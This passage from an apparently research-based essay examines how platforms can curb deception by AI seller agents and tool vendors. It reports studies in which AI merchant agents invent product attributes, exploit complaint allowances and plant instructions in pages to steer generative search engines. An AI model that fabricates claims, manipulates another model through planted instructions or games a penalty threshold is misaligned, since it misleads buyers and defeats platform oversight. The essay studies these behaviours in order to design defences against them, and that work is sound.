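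The argument depends on proof being cheap. If a laboratory test costs $6, the best maker still publishes, because it keeps $24 after paying for the test and would get only $20 by staying silent. The middling maker would keep $14 after the test but gets $15 by staying silent, so it doesn't publish, and buyers can't tell its light from the worst one.

Buyers also have to treat a seller's failure to disclose information as a bad sign. The models that Vishwakarma and colleagues tested favored reviews with a price and specifications over reviews without them, but could not distinguish measured figures from invented ones. Rewarding any stated figure encourages sellers to make figures up, so buyers have to reward proof to encourage disclosure.

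A platform can sometimes supply the proof itself. *Toolflation* suggests that a tool store could show records of what each tool returns next to the vendor's description. The paper's tests took 300 runs per platform, which gives an idea of the work involved. With such a record, a buyer would have seen that the database of seller contacts could not answer any of the questions, whatever its description claimed.

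Nobody has yet tested whether buyer agents would use these records properly. Wang's experiment is encouraging, since a small model chose the capable tool far more often when the tools' limits appeared in separate fields without sales text. But a new tool has no record, and an old record can mislead if the vendor has since changed the tool. A good record also doesn't guarantee correct output. The test runs in *Toolflation* checked only that a value had a valid form, so a tool that returned a plausible but wrong price would have passed.

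### A penalty based on complaints

A shop that sells bicycle lights can't see how long the batteries last, only the complaints it receives, some of them from customers who misread the manual. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang and colleagues studied how much a platform can achieve with complaints alone. They built simulated markets from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands, typically with 30 AI agents competing as merchants. Each agent saw part of its product's record and its rivals' listings before writing its own listing. The agents ran on four models from 2024 and 2025.

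The researchers measured fabrication as the share of a merchant's added attributes that the product's full record did not support. For example, a merchant who sees only that a light is rechargeable and weighs 90 grams might add "waterproof", "crash-tested" and "six-hour battery". If the hidden part of the record confirms only the battery life, the fabrication rate is two out of three, or 67%. This is an imperfect measure of dishonesty, because a lucky guess counts as supported and a true claim that the brand left out of its catalogue counts as fabricated.

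Plain instructions to be honest did not work well. Yang and colleagues tried six wordings, from a polite request to a checklist. When the merchants were also told to win at all costs, they fabricated 43% to 93% of their additions, compared with 82% to 99% when honesty was not mentioned. The most effective wording, a warning that fabrication would damage the merchant's reputation, lowered the rate to 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 48% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only to 72% for Llama 3.3 and 81% for Gemma 3. A single sentence had worked much better in *Toolflation*, where the models were newer and were not told to win at all costs.

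AI buyers chose a listing with one invented feature over an honest listing for the same product at least 80% of the time. They may have preferred more features, true or not, but sellers have the same incentive to invent them either way.

The proposed penalty uses only the complaint rate. Suppose that a listing misleads a share h of its buyers. Misled buyers complain with probability d, and satisfied buyers complain by mistake with probability e. Leaving out random variation,

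complaint rate = d·h + e·(1 − h)

The platform tolerates complaints up to an allowance τ, set slightly above e. Beyond that, it lowers the seller's reputation, r, which runs from 0 to 1:

penalty = c · (1 + λr) · max(0, complaint rate − τ)

Here c sets the overall strictness. Yang and colleagues set λ at about 3.6, so a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much per excess complaint as one with none. They reason that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so each complaint about a trusted seller probably reflects more deception. Reputation recovers gradually, but a seller with a low reputation reaches fewer buyers.

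If e is 5%, d is 45% and the allowance is 7.5%, an honest seller has a complaint rate of 5% and pays nothing. A seller that misleads half its buyers has a rate of 25% and pays for the 17.5 points above the allowance.

With the allowance, honest sellers kept all their sales in the simulations, compared with 89% without it and 96% under three established reputation rules. The penalty also did best with all four models on a combined measure of misled buyers and honest sellers' lost sales.

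But the penalty alone hardly changed what merchants wrote. Fabrication fell only when a merchant whose reputation had dropped also received a note reminding it to watch its reputation and sales and reconsider what it had changed. The note did not mention honesty, and a neutral note sent at the same moments had no effect. When the reminder stayed in the merchants' memory, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points with the two models that had fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 with the others. Without that memory, merchants began fabricating again as soon as their reputation recovered.

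A platform can set the penalty, but it usually can't put a reminder into a vendor's agent. The penalty could still work through selection. If lying lowers sales, an owner who copies the prompts of the best-selling agents will stop copying those that lie, even if no agent works out why its sales fell. Yang and colleagues did not test this, and their comparison of penalties used merchants that received the reminder.

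A seller can also exploit the allowance. With the figures above, a seller that misleads about 6% of its buyers has a complaint rate of exactly 7.5% and incurs no penalty. Yang and colleagues calculated that a seller that lied optimally would mislead only 2.3% of buyers in their basic setting, but 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common. AI merchants told to exploit the allowance lied too much, fabricating 47% to 77% of their additions, and lost their reputations. An agent that could test many listings would probably get closer to the limit.

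The penalty fails if misled buyers complain barely more often than satisfied ones, which might happen when few people check the claim. Sellers could also abuse the penalty by filing false complaints against rivals, or escape it by returning under a new name. The experiment did not include either tactic.

### Making honest rewriting pay

A search engine can try to increase the rewards for honesty as well as the penalties for lying. In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues report an encouraging result from comparing their rewriting system, AutoGEO, with attacks. AutoGEO starts with questions for which an engine drew heavily on one page and barely used another. A language model explains each difference, and the system condenses thousands of explanations into rules, such as covering a topic comprehensively. Another model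 then rewrites pages to follow them.

On research questions answered by Gemini, AutoGEO raised a page's share of the answer from 20.2% to 43.8%, while two attacks that planted instructions in the page reached only about 31%. The attacks also made the answers slightly less clear and insightful, while AutoGEO slightly improved them. Rewriting a page can therefore work better than planting instructions in it, which counts against premise 4 for that kind of manipulation. However, AutoGEO was not tested against invented evidence, which works better than planted instructions on recent models. With one engine, Claude 3 Haiku, AutoGEO also lowered citation precision on the research questions from 96.5% to 85.0%. Citation precision measures how well citations support the statements attached to them.

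In *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026) had AutoGEO rewrite shopping pages for five rounds while the engine warned its model about manipulation. The pages accumulated unsupported claims and invented details, and both the pages and the engine's answers ended up worse than without rewriting.

Xu and colleagues argue that a defence which only punishes gives publishers no profitable way to improve. Their alternative, called VCR for "verifiable-content rewards", compares each page with its previous version:

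1. The engine infers which rewriting tricks publishers are using and gives each page a suspicion score, based on how closely it matches those tricks and how much it has changed.
2. A language model counts the facts that the new version makes more prominent and that the old version supports.
3. The engine subtracts a credit for each such fact from the suspicion score, up to a limit.
4. It places less suspicious pages earlier in the model's input and adds a warning about the tricks, but removes nothing.

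Suppose a page has a suspicion score of 0.6 and each credited fact lowers it by 0.1. Moving a product's six-hour battery life, weight and waterproof rating from a footnote to the first paragraph would halve the score to 0.3, while adding "industry-leading" would not lower it at all.

The table compares VCR with three conventional defences on shopping questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the engine. The first two columns of figures come from the paper, and the last is calculated from them.

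| Defence | Rewritten pages' visibility that the defence took away | Final exposure, compared with no rewriting | Implied gain from rewriting without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning and reordering | 2.7% | −2.0% | +0.7% |
| Removing suspicious pages | 50.2% | −50.8% | −1.2% |
| Deleting typical phrases | −1.0% | 0.0% | −1.0% |
| VCR | 14.4% | +2.2% | +19% |

Xu and colleagues add the first two columns to get a net score, and VCR has the highest score with every dataset and engine they tried. The score is hard to interpret because its formula makes it positive whenever the rewriting would have gained visibility without a defence. VCR's lead therefore mostly means that publishers wrote more effective pages under it. The engine then removed nearly all of their gain. The remaining 2% is within the range that the researchers treat as no change, so a publisher would have little financial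 reason to add the facts.

Direct ratings of the pages are better evidence that VCR improved them. On a scale from 0 to 1, a language model rated the factual accuracy of pages at 0.82 under VCR and 0.78 to 0.79 under the other defences. The generated answers improved less, scoring 0.520 under VCR and at most 0.515 under the other defences.

VCR can only check whether a new version of a page agrees with the old one. If a page falsely claimed a ten-hour battery from the start, the publisher could earn credit by moving that claim to the top. A new page can't earn credit because it has no earlier version. Xu and colleagues also tried checking claims against outside pages, but many fabrications went undetected when an attacker created a supporting page. Publishers who knew the VCR rule reduced VCR's net score, but it still did better than a simple warning.

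### Ranking for variety

Copying would be less attractive if a ranker gave no credit for repeating what a higher-ranked listing already offered. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* tests this idea mathematically. Reinman, Madmon and colleagues represent each page, and each thing a searcher might want, as a point in space, and treat pages closer to a want as more relevant to it. They analyse two established ways of diversifying results.

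The first method favours pages that meet needs higher-ranked pages have neglected, but it can make every publisher write the same page. Suppose half of the people searching for a bicycle light want one for city streets and half want one for forest trails. Their needs are then symmetric around a compromise, and a page about an all-purpose light is provably each publisher's best choice, whatever the others do. If the needs are not symmetric, there may be no equilibrium.

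The second method rewards a page for differing from those above it, and an exact copy earns its publisher nothing. Two publishers then settle on different pages, but three may keep rewriting forever. The researchers also construct a ranking rule that always has an equilibrium. It scores a page by how much it would add for the user if placed next, below the pages already ranked. Publishers can still settle on identical pages, though, as they do under the new version of the first method when the wants are symmetric.

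The model assumes that publishers make only honest changes. If they could lie, a reward for being different would slow the copying of false claims, but it might also encourage each publisher to invent a feature that nobody else claims.

### What search engines and tool stores prohibit

Written rules already cover most of the manipulation in these experiments. Google treats attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers as spam, along with hidden text, keyword stuffing and false information about a business. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), Google added the wording about AI answers on 15 May 2026 to clarify existing rules. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

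Google's rule on "scaled content abuse" prohibits producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, with little value for users. The rule applies whether people or programs write the pages, and Google does not ban text just because an AI wrote it. A seller agent can therefore publish one accurate page, but not 10,000 slight variations of it.

Microsoft's Bing goes further in regulating wording. Search Engine Journal reports that Bing's rewritten guidelines cover language engineered to trigger citations or AI responses, as well as commands to its language models. The rule on engineered language is harder to apply than a ban on hidden text, because clear headings and direct answers may also attract citations.

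Google also prohibits automated queries without permission, including checks of a page's rank, and this rule could weaken selection itself. A seller agent that rewrites its page every hour needs to know whether its position improved, so blocking rank checks would slow its learning. Blocking them would also slow honest agents, and a seller could still learn from sales.

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* set stricter standards for ChatGPT's directory of add-ons. A tool's description must match its behaviour and explain relevant limitations. It may not include unverifiable claims, disparaging remarks about alternatives or attempts to make the model prefer one plugin over others. The guidelines list "best" and "pick_me" as unsuitable words for a tool's name. They would rule out Wang's "world-class" weather tool, the instruction that a tool "should be called whenever possible", and the false descriptions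 that Gemini's sellers wrote in *Toolflation*.

OpenAI also requires developers to verify their identity. This raises L in the inequality, because a seller banned from the directory will find it harder to return under another name.

These rules change payoffs only as far as somebody enforces them. In the earlier replicator example, an audit had to remove about 9% of deceptive listings per round to stop a strategy with a 10% advantage from spreading. None of these published policies gives a catch rate, so we can't tell from them whether a platform removes enough. A platform may be able to enforce a ban on commands easily by reading the text, but to enforce a ban on false descriptions it has to run the tool or test the product.

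### The cost of strict filters to small sellers

A stricter filter can hurt the honest sellers it is meant to protect. Martinez warns that a filter against promotional language may penalise small publishers that legitimately describe their own products. A permissive filter, however, favours whoever can produce the most text.

When most listings are honest, even a fairly accurate filter removes many of them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 listings are deceptive, and a filter removes 80% of those and 10% of the honest ones. It removes 40 deceptive listings and 95 honest ones. If it removed only 1% of the honest listings, about ten would be lost.

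Honest small sellers are also more likely to be penalized by chance. In the example of the complaint penalty, satisfied buyers complain by mistake 5% of the time and the platform tolerates a rate of 7.5%. An honest shop with 20 sales goes over the limit if it gets two or more complaints, which has a 26% chance. An honest shop with 1,000 sales would need at least 76 complaints, and the chance of that is well below 1 in 1,000. A platform could correct for this by waiting for more sales before it punishes a small shop, but a dishonest seller could then avoid the penalty by repeatedly opening new small shops.

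The objection is strongest against removal. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, removing suspicious pages halved the rewritten pages' exposure, though not all of those pages were dishonest. Demoting a doubtful listing or asking for evidence does less damage when the filter is wrong. But these milder penalties also deter fewer liars, and in Hu's model, partly reducing the success of attacks can even make attacking more tempting.

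Appeals help correct mistakes. Google lets sites ask it to reconsider a penalty under its "site reputation" policy, which covers outside content that a site publishes mainly to exploit its own good ranking. Eligible sites can then take the dispute to mediation. For users in the European Economic Area, Google no longer demotes such pages by hand, but it may rank them independently of the rest of the site. A large publisher can afford to pursue an appeal, but a one-person shop may lose its busiest season waiting for an answer.

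Deposits and laboratory tests pose a similar problem. An $8 deposit on an $8 product means little to a large retailer but could tie up most of a small seller's cash. Records that the platform collects are fairer in this respect because sellers don't pay for them individually, but new sellers start with none.

### Who is liable for an agent's false claim

In Britain, a business is responsible under consumer law for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent, according to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). Businesses that break the law face fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher, and may have to compensate customers. The guidance is not legally binding, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using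 AI agents* (2026), but the laws it explains are.

On this view, a shop would be responsible for its agent's false claim of a ten-hour battery life even if it had only asked the agent to increase sales. The CMA expects businesses to test agents before using them, have people check the agents' work regularly, and correct problems quickly. These duties give a shop a reason to care how its agent wins sales. They also apply to companies that choose for consumers. If a comparison service uses an AI agent to recommend deals, the CMA expects it to disclose how it ranks them and any links with suppliers.

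American and European law also prohibit misleading sales claims. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices without proving intent to deceive. Its rule on consumer reviews, in force since October 2024, bans reviews by people who do not exist, including customers invented by AI. The European Union has specifically banned fake consumer reviews and search results that hide paid placement since 2022. Reviews by invented customers like those who praised the imaginary smartwatch on Chinese television would therefore be illegal in both markets.

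Liability is less clear for a company that only supplies the writing tool. In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI service could generate detailed customer reviews from very little input. In December 2025 the agency set aside the resulting order, and the head of its consumer protection bureau argued that the possibility of misuse was not enough to condemn a service. A developer whose seller agent invents claims that the vendor didn't request is in a different position from one whose customers ask for fake reviews, so the Rytr case does not settle who should be liable for those claims.

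Fines deter established companies more than short-lived ones. A retailer with a worldwide turnover of $10 million risks a fine of up to $1 million under the British rules. If exaggerating battery life would earn it an extra $50,000, the maximum fine would make the lie unprofitable if the chance of being fined exceeded 5%. A shop that sells $100,000 worth of lights and closes within three months could in theory face a fine larger than its total sales, but the regulator would have to find it while it still had money to pay.

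Consumer law may also not cover some sales between agents. It protects people who buy for themselves, but many customers of a data tool are businesses, which generally have to rely on contract law or other rules. A company may not notice that its agent picked a useless tool because of a false description, and a loss of a few cents per call is rarely worth a lawsuit. The store that runs the tool is much better placed to detect the pattern across thousands of calls.
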